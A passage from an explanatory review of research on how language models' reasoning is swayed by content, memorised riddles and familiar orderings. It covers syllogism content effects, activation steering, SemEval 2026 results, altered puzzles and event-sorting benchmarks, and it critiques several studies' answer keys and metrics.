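For Qwen2.5-32B, answering in one word, this gives (100 − 60.92 + 98.04 − 67.50) / 2 = 34.8 percentage points, or 0.348. As in the refund example, this is the gap in accuracy between agreement and conflict cases. With each cell weighted equally, the model was right on 99.0% of the agreement cases and 64.2% of the conflict cases.

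The formula also measures how much a true conclusion raises the share of "valid" answers, averaged over valid and invalid arguments. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 32.5% of the invalid arguments when the conclusion was true, but only 2% when it was false. A model that answers "valid" every time has a content effect of zero, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a model reasons well.

Here are the results for five of the ten models, in percent for accuracy and percentage points for the content effect.

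| Model | Accuracy, one word | CE, one word | Accuracy, chain of thought | CE, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.7 | 41.8 | 89.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.6 | 34.8 | 94.6 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.5 | 21.3 | 96.7 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 87.3 | 18.2 | 97.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.9 | 6.3 | 95.6 | 6.4 |

The models may make these errors because they apply a slightly different rule. In everyday English, a "valid argument" often means one with true premises as well as correct logic. A model that required true premises would reject every valid argument with a false conclusion, since at least one premise must be false. But it would also have no reason to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is true, and Qwen2.5-32B did that about a third of the time. The different rule can therefore explain, at most, the rejections of valid arguments.

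The chain of thought helps to identify what went wrong, as it did for Qwen3 with the invented languages. Most of the errors in conflict cases disappear when the model can write out the steps. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on valid arguments with false conclusions rose from 60.9% to 93.1%. So the model had most of the logic it needed, and plausibility seems to have overridden it when the model had to answer immediately. The improvement depends on the model actually writing the steps. With two other wordings of the chain-of-thought prompt, Qwen2.5-7B mostly answered directly anyway, and its average accuracy over the three wordings was 75.5%, about the same as with one-word answers. Qwen3-32B is an exception, because its accuracy improved but its small content effect didn't shrink.

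### Two directions in the activations

To look for the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues gave the models a second task, in which they read a single statement such as "All evergreens are pines" and judged whether it was true or false. In both tasks the researchers recorded the activations at each layer, at the last position before the answer. They then computed two vectors for each layer by subtracting averages, much as Li and Kim did for grammar:

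validity vector = average activations before "valid" − average before "invalid"

plausibility vector = average activations before "true" − average before "false"

They sorted the examples by the model's answer, even when it was wrong, to get vectors for what the model treats as valid or true.

They then tested whether each vector controls the judgement it came from. If the model was going to answer "invalid", they added the validity vector to its activations, and if it was going to answer "valid", they subtracted the vector. This changed almost no answers in the early layers but reversed nearly all of them in the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B. The plausibility vector had the same effect on judgements of truth.

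The researchers then compared the two vectors in the layers where steering worked, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average similarity was between 0.53 and 0.64, although the paper elsewhere gives the lower end as 0.48. For comparison, they also computed vectors for whether one term is broader or narrower than another and for whether a request is harmful or harmless. Their similarity to the validity vector was between 0.10 and 0.13 for one and between −0.12 and −0.17 for the other.

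Adding the plausibility vector while a model judged an argument could also turn "invalid" into "valid", and adding the validity vector while it judged a statement could turn "false" into "true". At the most effective layer, this steering reversed more than three quarters of the answers in nine of the ten models and about half in the tenth, Qwen3-4B.

Models with more similar vectors tended to have larger content effects. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with an increase of about 5.6 points in the content effect (95% confidence interval: 1 to 10 points). The interval is wide, and the 57 results come from only ten models.

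Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to separate the model's judgements of validity and truth. They subtracted the average activations in the truth task from those in the validity task, regardless of the answers, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations as it judged arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B the content effect fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. These figures imply that accuracy rose from about 64% to 79% on conflict cases and fell from about 99% to 86% on agreement cases. Plausibility had been producing many of the model's correct answers as well as its errors, and reducing its influence did not make the model better at logic.

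In Qwen3-14B the content effect fell from 21.3 to 4.3 points, and the paper reports a rise in accuracy from 86.5% to 96.7%. The second accuracy figure may be a copying error, because the paper gives the same figure, 96.70, for this model with a chain of thought. If it is correct, the rise is a real improvement in reasoning. The researchers also tried several scaling factors and layers and kept the best, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

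### A shared concept or a shared yes

The vectors might be similar because the models have partly merged the concepts of validity and truth, or because both vectors contain a general direction for approval. Both vectors come from the point just before the answer, and "valid" and "true" are both ways of approving what the prompt presents. If the vectors share a direction for approval, adding either one will push the model towards a positive answer in both tasks. They could then be similar even in a model whose judgements of validity never depended on the truth of the conclusion. This second explanation fits the finding that steering works only in late layers, where the network is close to choosing its next word.

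The controls show that two tasks don't get similar vectors just because each has two possible answers. Shared vocabulary isn't enough either, since the comparison of broader and narrower terms used the same labradors and canines as the syllogisms. However, neither "broader" nor "harmless" means yes, so these controls don't distinguish a shared concept from a shared way of approving. A better control would use arbitrary labels, with "A" standing for valid in half of the prompts and for invalid in the other half, and the same for true and false. The effect of the answer word would then cancel out in the averages, and vectors that were still similar would be much better evidence of a shared concept.

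Even if a model represents "yes" the same way for questions about validity and truth, this does not by itself explain the content effect, because something must still cause a true conclusion to produce a yes when the question is about validity. The explanation that the model merges the two concepts also has a difficulty. Bertolazzi and colleagues found no significant difference in the similarity of the concepts' vectors between one-word answers and chains of thought, although the content effect was much smaller with a chain of thought. Similar vectors are therefore not enough to produce a large bias. The most likely explanation seems to be that both judgements pass through a common final stage, and that the bias depends on what information reaches it. When a model has to answer at once, this information includes the truth of the conclusion as well as the form of the argument. After a chain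 of thought, the written steps largely determine the answer.

Research on how the network processes syllogisms supports the same conclusion. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas, who traced a three-stage mechanism for syllogisms. Other parts of the network, which carry beliefs about the world, interfere with this mechanism. On this evidence, the models have a procedure that depends on the form of the argument, but its result is only one influence on the answer.

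### A competition to remove the effect

In 2026, SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, included a task on the content effect. Teams had to build systems that judged syllogisms by their form, in English and eleven other languages. In two of the four subtasks, the systems also had to find the relevant premises among irrelevant ones.

The competition defined the content effect differently, so its numbers can't be compared with those above. Its measure averages the difference in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments with the difference between valid and invalid ones. The second difference can be large in a system that ignores content but tends toward one answer. For example, Akinfaderin and Diallo used a language model to translate each syllogism into logical notation and a logic program to decide whether it was valid. This system was right on 50.5% of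 the valid arguments with believable conclusions and 53.9% of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the figures were 98.0% and 97.2%. Bertolazzi's formula gives a content effect of about −2 points, close to zero, but the competition's measure gives 26.3.

The same problem affects their finding that Llama 4 Maverick's content effect rose from 3.8 with worked examples alone to 10.1 when the examples included reasoning steps. The increase might reflect a stronger preference for one answer, so it doesn't clearly contradict what Bertolazzi and colleagues found about chains of thought.

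The ranking in the competition also depended heavily on chance. Its formula was:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

This severely penalises even a small content effect. The English test had only 191 syllogisms, about 48 in each cell, so one error changes a cell's accuracy by about two points. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, simulated systems that make errors at the same rate in all four cells and so have no true content effect. They calculated that such a system with 98% accuracy would still show an average content effect of about 2.3, enough to cut its score to less than half the maximum. Only four real submissions on the English test had a content effect that such chance errors could not easily explain.

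Some of the most successful systems used a language model to interpret the argument and a separate program to check its logic. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model and text-matching rules to identify the form of each argument, then looked it up in a table of the 24 forms that are valid in classical logic. They got a perfect score of 100 on the English test. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a similar method. Kartáč and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to translate the sentences into logical formulas and a theorem prover to check them. This method was right 95.8% of the time on their validation data, compared with 84.2% when they asked the same model directly whether each argument was valid.

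The shop owner could similarly have the model find the purchase date and let a few lines of code count the days. This keeps a sad story out of the calculation, though the story might still affect how the model reads the request. Akinfaderin and Diallo's final system used the logic program only when five language-model classifiers split three to two. The program overruled the majority 30 times and was wrong 11 of those times, always by rejecting a valid argument after a translation error. In one case the translating model seems to have misread "no humans that are not made of glass" as a statement that no humans are made of glass. Eight of the 11 arguments had unbelievable content, which suggests that plausibility can influence the translation too, though with so few cases this may be chance.

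Training can also teach a model to ignore content. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms with abstract placeholders in place of the real nouns. The model reached 96.3% accuracy, with a content effect of 2.15 by the competition's measure. No conclusion about placeholders is more believable than another, so the model can learn only from the form.

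Even in logic, the experimenter has to specify which rules count. Kartáč and colleagues attributed ten of the 21 errors on their validation data to wrong labels in the dataset, nine to differences between kinds of logic and only two to their system. One such difference is existential import. In Aristotle's logic, "all dragons breathe fire" and "all dragons are reptiles" together imply that some reptiles breathe fire, because dragons are assumed to exist. Modern logic does not include this assumption, so the argument is invalid. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) uses the difference to trace which logic successive models apply.

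### Arguments about obligations

The refund policy is about what a shop must and may do, which ordinary syllogisms don't cover. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five models on inferences about obligation and permission. For example, if something is not obligatory, one may leave it undone. This inference is easy to accept when the premise is "It is not obligatory to eat breakfast" and harder when it is "It is not obligatory to care for your children", although the form is the same. A third set of problems used invented words, so their content made no answer more plausible than another.

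GPT-4o, answering without a chain of thought or worked examples, got 94.0% of the problems right when the content agreed with common sense, 87.3% when it was nonsense and 72.3% when it went against common sense. Compared with the nonsense baseline, accuracy was about 7 points higher when the content agreed with common sense and 15 points lower when it went against it. Three of the other four models also did better on content that agreed with common sense than on content that went against it.

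The paper reports the opposite for the fifth model, Phi-4, with 88.0% on problems that went against common sense and 75.9% on problems that agreed with it. These two figures were probably swapped. The other models' percentages fit totals of 220 problems that went against common sense and 200 that agreed with it, and Phi-4's fit those totals only if its two figures are switched back. If they were swapped, all five models showed a content effect.

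A chain of thought helped much less on these single-premise inferences than on the syllogisms of Bertolazzi and colleagues. GPT-4o's overall accuracy went from 84.2% to 85.3%, and two of the other models got slightly worse. One reason may be that the rules are less clear. The answer key counts "You can choose to take care of your health" as a consequence of "You must take care of your health", because whatever is obligatory is also permitted. GPT-4o rejected the inference on the grounds that "can choose" suggests an option, which is a sensible reading.

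In another case, the answer key departs from textbook logic. In the standard logic of obligation, "You must tell the truth" implies "You must tell the truth or lie". Most people find this inference absurd, and the key lists it as invalid, so models that accepted it lost marks. When the prompt included one worked example of each pattern, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 97.0%. This rise would be expected if many of its errors came from the prompt not specifying the test's conventions, though the model could also have copied the answers from the examples.

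Ozeki and colleagues also tested longer arguments with two premises, where a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 78.3% to 85.9%. The content made less difference in these problems. GPT-4o scored 83.1% when the content agreed with common sense and 78.8% when it contradicted common sense, but only 73.1% on nonsense, so unfamiliar words may have lowered accuracy more than unbelievable conclusions did.

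Like repeating the refund policy on request, drawing correct conclusions from it does not show that a model will obey it.

### Newer models

The effect is much smaller in the strongest models of 2025. Poddar and colleagues gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models and compared their accuracy on agreement cases and conflict cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 100% of the agreement cases and 99.2% of the conflict cases right. The gap was also below 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6. At the other extreme, Llama 3.2 3B had a gap of 46.9 points.

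That last figure is little evidence about belief, however, because Poddar and colleagues counted arguments with nonsense words as unbelievable, which left the two groups with different shares of invalid arguments. The totals they give imply that 64 of the 82 agreement cases are invalid but only 20 of the 78 conflict cases are. A model that answered "incorrect" to everything would therefore be right on 78% of the agreement cases and 26% of the conflict cases, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. The small gaps of the best models are more trustworthy because those models made almost no errors.

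Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, tested models on 5,000 Japanese syllogisms, all valid and all with unbelievable conclusions. GPT-5-mini accepted 99.7% of them, while Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, accepted 7.2%. Because the correct answer is always yes, a high score could also come from a general tendency to agree, but a very low score can't come from guessing. On a separate set of more than 300 syllogisms that conflict with common beliefs, GPT-5-mini scored 91.9%, so its near-perfect result does not fully carry over.

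The amount of reasoning still made a large difference to one of these newer models, GPT-5-nano, which accepted 98.8% of the 5,000 arguments at medium reasoning effort and 69.2% at the lowest. Qwen3-32B scored over 99% with its reasoning mode on or off, but the prompt did not forbid explanations, so it may have worked through the arguments in its answer. When Bertolazzi and colleagues limited Qwen3-32B to one word, it accepted 89.7% of their valid arguments with false conclusions.

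None of these results covers a frontier model released in 2026. Such models are considerably stronger and will probably make very few errors on a three-sentence syllogism if they can reason first. This is less certain when a developer reduces reasoning to save time or money, or when the argument is spread over a long document and nobody has asked the model to check its logic. GPT-5-nano's loss of almost 30 points is a good reason to test a model at the setting it will run on.

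## Familiar riddles and puzzles with one condition changed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy comes to town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday. The usual answer is that his horse is called Friday. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, it needs no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that has read the original many times may still mention the horse.

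In the syllogisms, a rule of logic conflicts with a belief about the world, and in an altered riddle, a stated condition conflicts with the remembered text of the original. The original riddle is an agreement case, since a model gets it right whether it works out the answer or recalls it, while the Monday version is a conflict case.

For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick, which gave them 30 pairs. In the cowboy pair, he arrives on Sunday and stays one night, then leaves on Sunday in the original and on Monday in the altered version. Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 people each answered three original and three altered riddles. The models were right on 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions, while people were right on 50.5% of the originals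 and 80.5% of the altered versions. In about nine out of ten of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick.

The averages hide large differences between models. Here are six of the nine, with the share of original riddles each could complete almost word for word from the opening.

| Model | Correct, original | Correct, altered | Completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
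| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |

### The effect of having memorized the riddle

The last column comes from a separate test, in which Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words in each original riddle and asked it to continue the text exactly. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the original text, then checked whether this score predicted the model's answers.

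Models with higher memory scores tended to do better on the original riddles and worse on the altered ones. A rise of one standard deviation in the memory score multiplied the odds of solving the original by 1.43 and the odds of solving the altered version by 0.76. If a model would otherwise get a question right half the time, that rise means about 59% for the original and 43% for the altered version. This pattern would be expected if models recall the familiar answer, whereas a general weakness at word problems would lower both scores.

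A model that has memorized a riddle doesn't always repeat the memorized answer when the riddle is changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the same share of riddles from memory, but Gemini scored 51 points higher on the altered versions because it switched to a literal reading on the large majority of them.

Another way to check for the influence of memory is to keep the logic of an altered puzzle and change its story. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* with puzzles they had made trivial. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour. The answer is no, and the proof takes some work. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, and the answer is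 plainly yes, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. The new story replaces the chameleons with football fans who switch teams.

All nine models did better with the new story, raising their average from about 52% to 62%. So they could follow some of the logic when the wording didn't resemble the original. The remaining failures are harder to interpret, because a model might still recognise the chameleon puzzle in the story about football shirts, or it might find the supposedly obvious questions hard for some other reason.

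A model can also answer a changed puzzle correctly while still using the original puzzle's method. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes to the version with 15 purple chameleons, but it applied the method from the original proof, found that it no longer ruled anything out, and never described the simple pairing.

### Problems with comparing models and people

The people in the riddle study had an advantage over the models because they each saw original and altered riddles in one sitting, so they could notice that some of the questions were straightforward. The models got every question in a separate conversation. The researchers also left out the eight answers from people who already knew the riddle, so few of the remaining participants had a memorized answer to resist. People who have one can make the same mistake as the models. When the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked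 in 1981 how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people said two, although they knew the ark was Noah's.

Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer to each question, but found that some questions had other good answers. For example, a cowboy who arrives just after midnight on Sunday can stay the night and leave on Sunday morning, an answer that doesn't depend on his horse's name. Accepting such answers raised people's score on the original riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%. The scoring policy therefore affects the size of the human effect, but not the main result, since all nine models did worse on the altered riddles under either policy.

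The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and the paper reports that no model ran in an extended reasoning mode. The Gemini models may have been an exception, because the researchers left them at their default settings and Google's Pro models normally reason before they answer. That could account for some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead, though it did little to help Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study still mostly measures how models answer without reasoning first.

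### When the model can reason first

A chain of thought removed most of the errors on syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, but *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that it often made results worse on familiar problems with a condition changed. The paper's test set, ReasoningTrap, has 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered maths problems. One puzzle is based on a famous question about how fast a pair of rabbits multiplies, whose answer is the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and worked out the Fibonacci sequence anyway.

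The researchers describe three patterns in such failures. In "interpretation overload", the model generates several readings of a clear condition and moves away from the obvious one. In "input distrust", it treats the question as containing a typing or translation error. In "partial instruction attention", it follows only some of the conditions, usually the later or more prominent ones.

These are the scores on the altered puzzles. In the last two rows, the reasoning version is a separate model.

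| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% |

Jang and colleagues also tried to distinguish models that missed a condition from models that dropped it later. They had another model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each answer reflected the altered problem. When Qwen3-32B reasoned, 96% of its answers passed this check, but only 38% of those that passed were correct, compared with 74% without reasoning. This suggests that the model registered the condition and later dropped it. However, the check is lenient, because an answer passed if any part of it resembled any step of the correct solution, and the first step is often just to restate the condition.

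The results probably differ from those on syllogisms because a model that remembers a puzzle also remembers its solution. Writing out the steps of an unfamiliar argument directs the model's attention to the argument's form, but doing so for a famous puzzle gives the model more chances to return to the old solution. Jang and colleagues measured this by comparing each paragraph of reasoning with the original solution and with the correct new one. In wrong answers, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on.

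Their maths problems deserve less weight, because some of the answer keys are wrong. One problem asks for every real number x such that (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. Another asks for the smallest positive value of an expression. The key gives 1/36, but (2·3·5 − 1·4·6)/(7·8·9) = 1/84 is smaller and also meets the conditions. The paper prints only six sample maths problems, including these two. A model that answers hastily may match such keys more often than one that works carefully. This makes it hard to interpret one of the paper's more striking results, in which stopping Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy on altered competition problems from 29.6% to 51.5%. On the original problems, the same limit cut accuracy from 72.8% to 28.7%.

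Other studies don't show the same harm from reasoning. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered 158 simple Chinese problems, for example by having two cars drive away from each other and still asking when they will meet. Scores were very low, and reasoning made almost no difference to them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.8% without reasoning and 25.1% with it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 21.4% without it and 23.8% with it.

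*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports that "thinking" helps models solve altered puzzles. The paper tests models on 149 variations of 25 classic puzzles, and uses the term "phantom recall" for a confident answer that fits only the original. Leading models were almost perfect on the originals, but on the altered versions o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%. The paper reports that these "thinking" scores are 30, 10 and 8 points higher than the "non-thinking" ones. But the non-thinking scores match those of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are different and in some cases older models, so the gains could come from any of the differences between the models.

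Instructions helped a little. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prompted models to read the problem twice, check each step, and avoid memorized solutions and unstated assumptions. Five small open models gained 5 to 10 points. The best of them, a Qwen model, rose from 49.7% to 56.4%, still far below the near-perfect scores of leading models on the originals.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave more recent models an altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another, and the contestant does better to switch. In the altered version, switching is the wrong choice, but several models still recommended it. Models that ran without a chain of thought did worst across the study's modified probability puzzles. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested models from late 2026 on 255 puzzles written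 by people. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%, but the puzzles were unaltered, so these scores don't show whether the models would notice a changed condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on altered riddles, which suggests that a strong model can learn to notice such changes, and its successors may well do better. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51 points lower, which is a reason to test each model rather than assume it has learned to.

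### Whether the model is correcting a typing error

Someone who types a famous riddle with one word wrong usually wants the famous answer. A model given "rides out on Monday" might read the condition correctly, reasonably suppose that the writer misremembered the riddle, and answer the question it thinks they meant to ask.

Some test questions encourage models to answer the familiar version. In one altered puzzle from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The puzzle asks how likely two of them are to collide, and the answer key gives zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4, which is correct if each ant picks a direction at random. One response included an explanation that the phrase had been read this way. This seems a fair way to correct a badly written question, since nobody can pick at random from a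 single option.

Tests of school maths show how much ambiguous questions can distort a result. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that one irrelevant clause could sharply lower a model's accuracy, in GPT-4o's case from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a 2026 repeat with newly written clauses, which at first produced a similar drop. But many of the clauses could reasonably affect the answer, such as a remark that three of a player's baskets later turned out to be worth two points instead of three. When the test used only the 117 of 945 clauses that a second model judged truly irrelevant, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points. That experiment added information instead of changing a condition, so it doesn't overturn the riddle results, but it does suggest that they need the same kind of audit.

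The most direct way to test the objection is to tell the model that the wording is intended. Yan and colleagues added a notice guaranteeing that the problems were correct and telling the model to follow their literal meaning. The average gap between original and altered problems shrank only from 52 points to 47. Some models improved more; o1, for example, rose from 29.9% to 41.0% on the altered problems. The notice may have misled models on the 32 of 158 altered problems that have no solution, because a guarantee of correctness could suggest that one exists. Jang and colleagues tried three similar hints on Qwen3-32B, which gained between 1 and 13 points on the altered maths problems.

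Charitable correction therefore seems to explain some of the failures, but probably only a small part in most of these models. A general notice can't settle this, because a model that ignores one sentence of a question may also ignore the notice. Individual answers can reveal more. One of Jang and colleagues' puzzles included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs). The model treated this statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi, although a typing error is very unlikely to produce such a sentence.

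A puzzle about a condemned man gave a similar result. In the original, he should choose the room of lions that haven't eaten for three years, because they must be dead. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed this to three days. GPT, Gemini and Claude still chose the lions and said that three days without food would have killed them or left them harmless. A reader who thought "days" was a mistake for "years" would have said that the lions had starved for years. The models kept "three days" but reused the old explanation, which is false for so short a time.

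Models also fail on questions that contain nothing they could mistake for a typing error. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Walking is the usual advice for a short trip, but the car has to be there. Models averaged 40% on questions with a hidden physical requirement of this kind. Because the requirement is unstated, this failure differs somewhat from overlooking a word in the question.

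Moving an altered puzzle to a new story, as Malek and colleagues did, doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A reader who took the change for a misprint would also do better there, because the new story has no famous version to correct it to. A better test would confirm the changed detail, for example by adding "He left on Monday, and this is not a misprint." A model that had been correcting the riddle should then give the plain answer. The tester could also ask for the day of departure before asking for the explanation. If the model gives Monday as the day but still explains the riddle with a horse named Friday, it has identified the condition and failed to use it.

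The two explanations also call for different remedies. Suppose the shop sets an unusual refund limit of 13 days, and its model grants a refund on day 20 as if the limit were 30. If the model assumed 13 was a typo, a sentence confirming the number should fix this, and the owner can also ask the model to report any correction it makes. If it still grants refunds on day 20 with that sentence in place, the familiar limit is probably overriding the stated one, and the calculation is better left to code.

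## Putting events and steps in order, and checking deadlines

Applying the refund rule requires comparing the purchase date with the request date. Any two dates can be put in order, even if no one has mentioned them together. But a model can often give the right order without comparing anything, because histories mostly present events in the order they happened and recipes list steps in the order cooks follow them. A model that puts the First World War before the Second may have compared 1914 with 1939, or it may have repeated a familiar sequence.

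### Events whose dates the model knows

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested whether models can sort events they can already date. They did this because some researchers tell models to use only information from before a certain date, which assumes the model understands "before". They asked GPT-4.1 for the year of each event and kept only those it dated correctly, which left 100 events, one from each year of the twentieth century. A wrong order therefore can't be due to a date the model didn't know.

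GPT-4.1 then sorted 20 shuffled lists of each length. Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ both measure how well two orders agree, and equal 1 for a perfect match. Kendall's τ is based on pairs, so the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. The last column roughly estimates how many lists would be entirely right if each pair independently had that chance of being right.

| Events | ρ | τ | Pairs in the right order | Lists exactly right | Expected from the pairs |
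|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 94% | 45% | 54% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 94% | 10% | 6% |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 93.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 83% | 0% | 0% |

The model's lists correlate highly with the correct order, but few match it exactly. The model may be ordering events by their rough era, which is enough to put an event from the 1920s before one from the 1960s, but not one from 1923 before one from 1926. If so, it isn't using the exact years it gave when asked.

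However, a model that compares the years but makes occasional mistakes would produce the same figures. A list of ten events has 45 pairs, so an error rate of 6% per pair leaves few lists without a mistake. Long tasks go wrong in this way even when there is no familiar order to fall back on. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on arithmetic procedures and found that the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 88.8% in 5-step procedures to 28.4% in 95-step ones.

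Events far apart in time should help to separate the two explanations, because a rough sense of era is enough to sort them. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman tried this with events from the past two thousand years, most of them 50 to 200 years apart. The share of lists in exactly the right order rose from 45% to 55% for five events and from 10% to 20% for ten, which is only two more lists out of 20 in each case. If vague dates were the whole problem, the rise should have been larger. But the selection only required a large share of pairs to be far apart, so some neighbouring events may still have been close.

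### A list the model can recite

The same study used US presidents, whose order models have certainly seen many times. It excluded Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump because their terms were not consecutive, leaving 43 names. GPT-4.1 ordered all 43 better than it ordered a random 20 of them, with a τ of 1.00 against 0.93. The longer list should have been harder for a model that compared dates.

In 95% of the trials with all 43 names, GPT-4.1 also added presidents who weren't on the list. The added names were always real presidents, so they must have been Cleveland and Trump. The model was told to sort the names provided, but it seems to have recited the full sequence instead. *The Canonical Order Problem* (2026) found a related pattern in the activations of a model that had to list the members of a set. The pattern was consistent with a stored standard order, and much of it disappeared when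 the prompt made the model start from a different member.

Reasoning removed these errors. GPT-5 at medium or high effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking sorted every list of presidents exactly. In one published trace, Claude wrote out the presidents with their terms and marked those "not on the list". This method is correct and shows that the model was keeping to the names provided, but it relies on a memorized list of presidents. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman did not report results for the reasoning models on the twentieth-century events, for which no list is as familiar, so the perfect scores don't show that these models can sort any events they can date.

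Whether a group of presidents were all alive at the same time is harder to answer by reciting. They were if the latest birth year is no later than the earliest death year. There are 123,410 possible groups of four, and hardly any text discusses any particular group. On sets of six questions with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-4.1 was right 95.0% of the time for pairs of presidents and 85.4% for groups of four. It must have combined what it knew about each president, though a rough sense of era would again be enough for many groups.

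### Steps that have to come first

In a recipe, one step can come before another because it has to or because the writer happened to put it there. *CAT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can tell the difference, using 57 recipes with diagrams that show which steps depend on which. Each of its 2,840 questions asks whether one step must happen before or after another. For example, shortcakes must go onto the baking tray before the cooling rack, but the cook can make the filling before or after the dough. Half of the correct answers are yes and half are no.

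When GPT-4o gave only an answer, it said yes to 92% of the questions about necessary orders and 81% of those about unnecessary ones, so it was right about 56% of the time. Most of the other models had a similar bias towards yes. The early reasoning model o1-preview did best, with an F1 score of 0.80. This measure balances missed cases against false alarms, and random answers would score about 0.5.

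GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 0.49 to 0.70 when the prompt asked it to answer and then explain. A model writes its text in order, so an explanation that comes after the answer can't have improved it. The improvement probably came from the prompt's different wording. The new prompt asked "why or why not" a step must come later, which may have made "no" seem a more acceptable answer. Part of the bias may therefore be a tendency to agree with the question.

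Lal and colleagues suspected that models rely on the printed order of steps. To check, they took pairs of recipe steps whose order doesn't matter, swapped them and asked the same question about the same step numbers. GPT-4o gave the same answer only 48% of the time. It had originally said no to just 19% of these questions, so at least 33% of its answers must have changed from yes to no. Printed position can't explain those changes, because the step numbers in the question stayed the same. The content of the steps must have mattered, perhaps which one usually comes first.

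Errors in the answer key may also explain some of the changes. The paper's example treats "Add sugar; beat until stiff peaks form" as part of making dough, although stiff peaks form in cream, not dough. If the sugar goes into the cream, the order does matter, and a model that changed its answer after the swap was right to do so.

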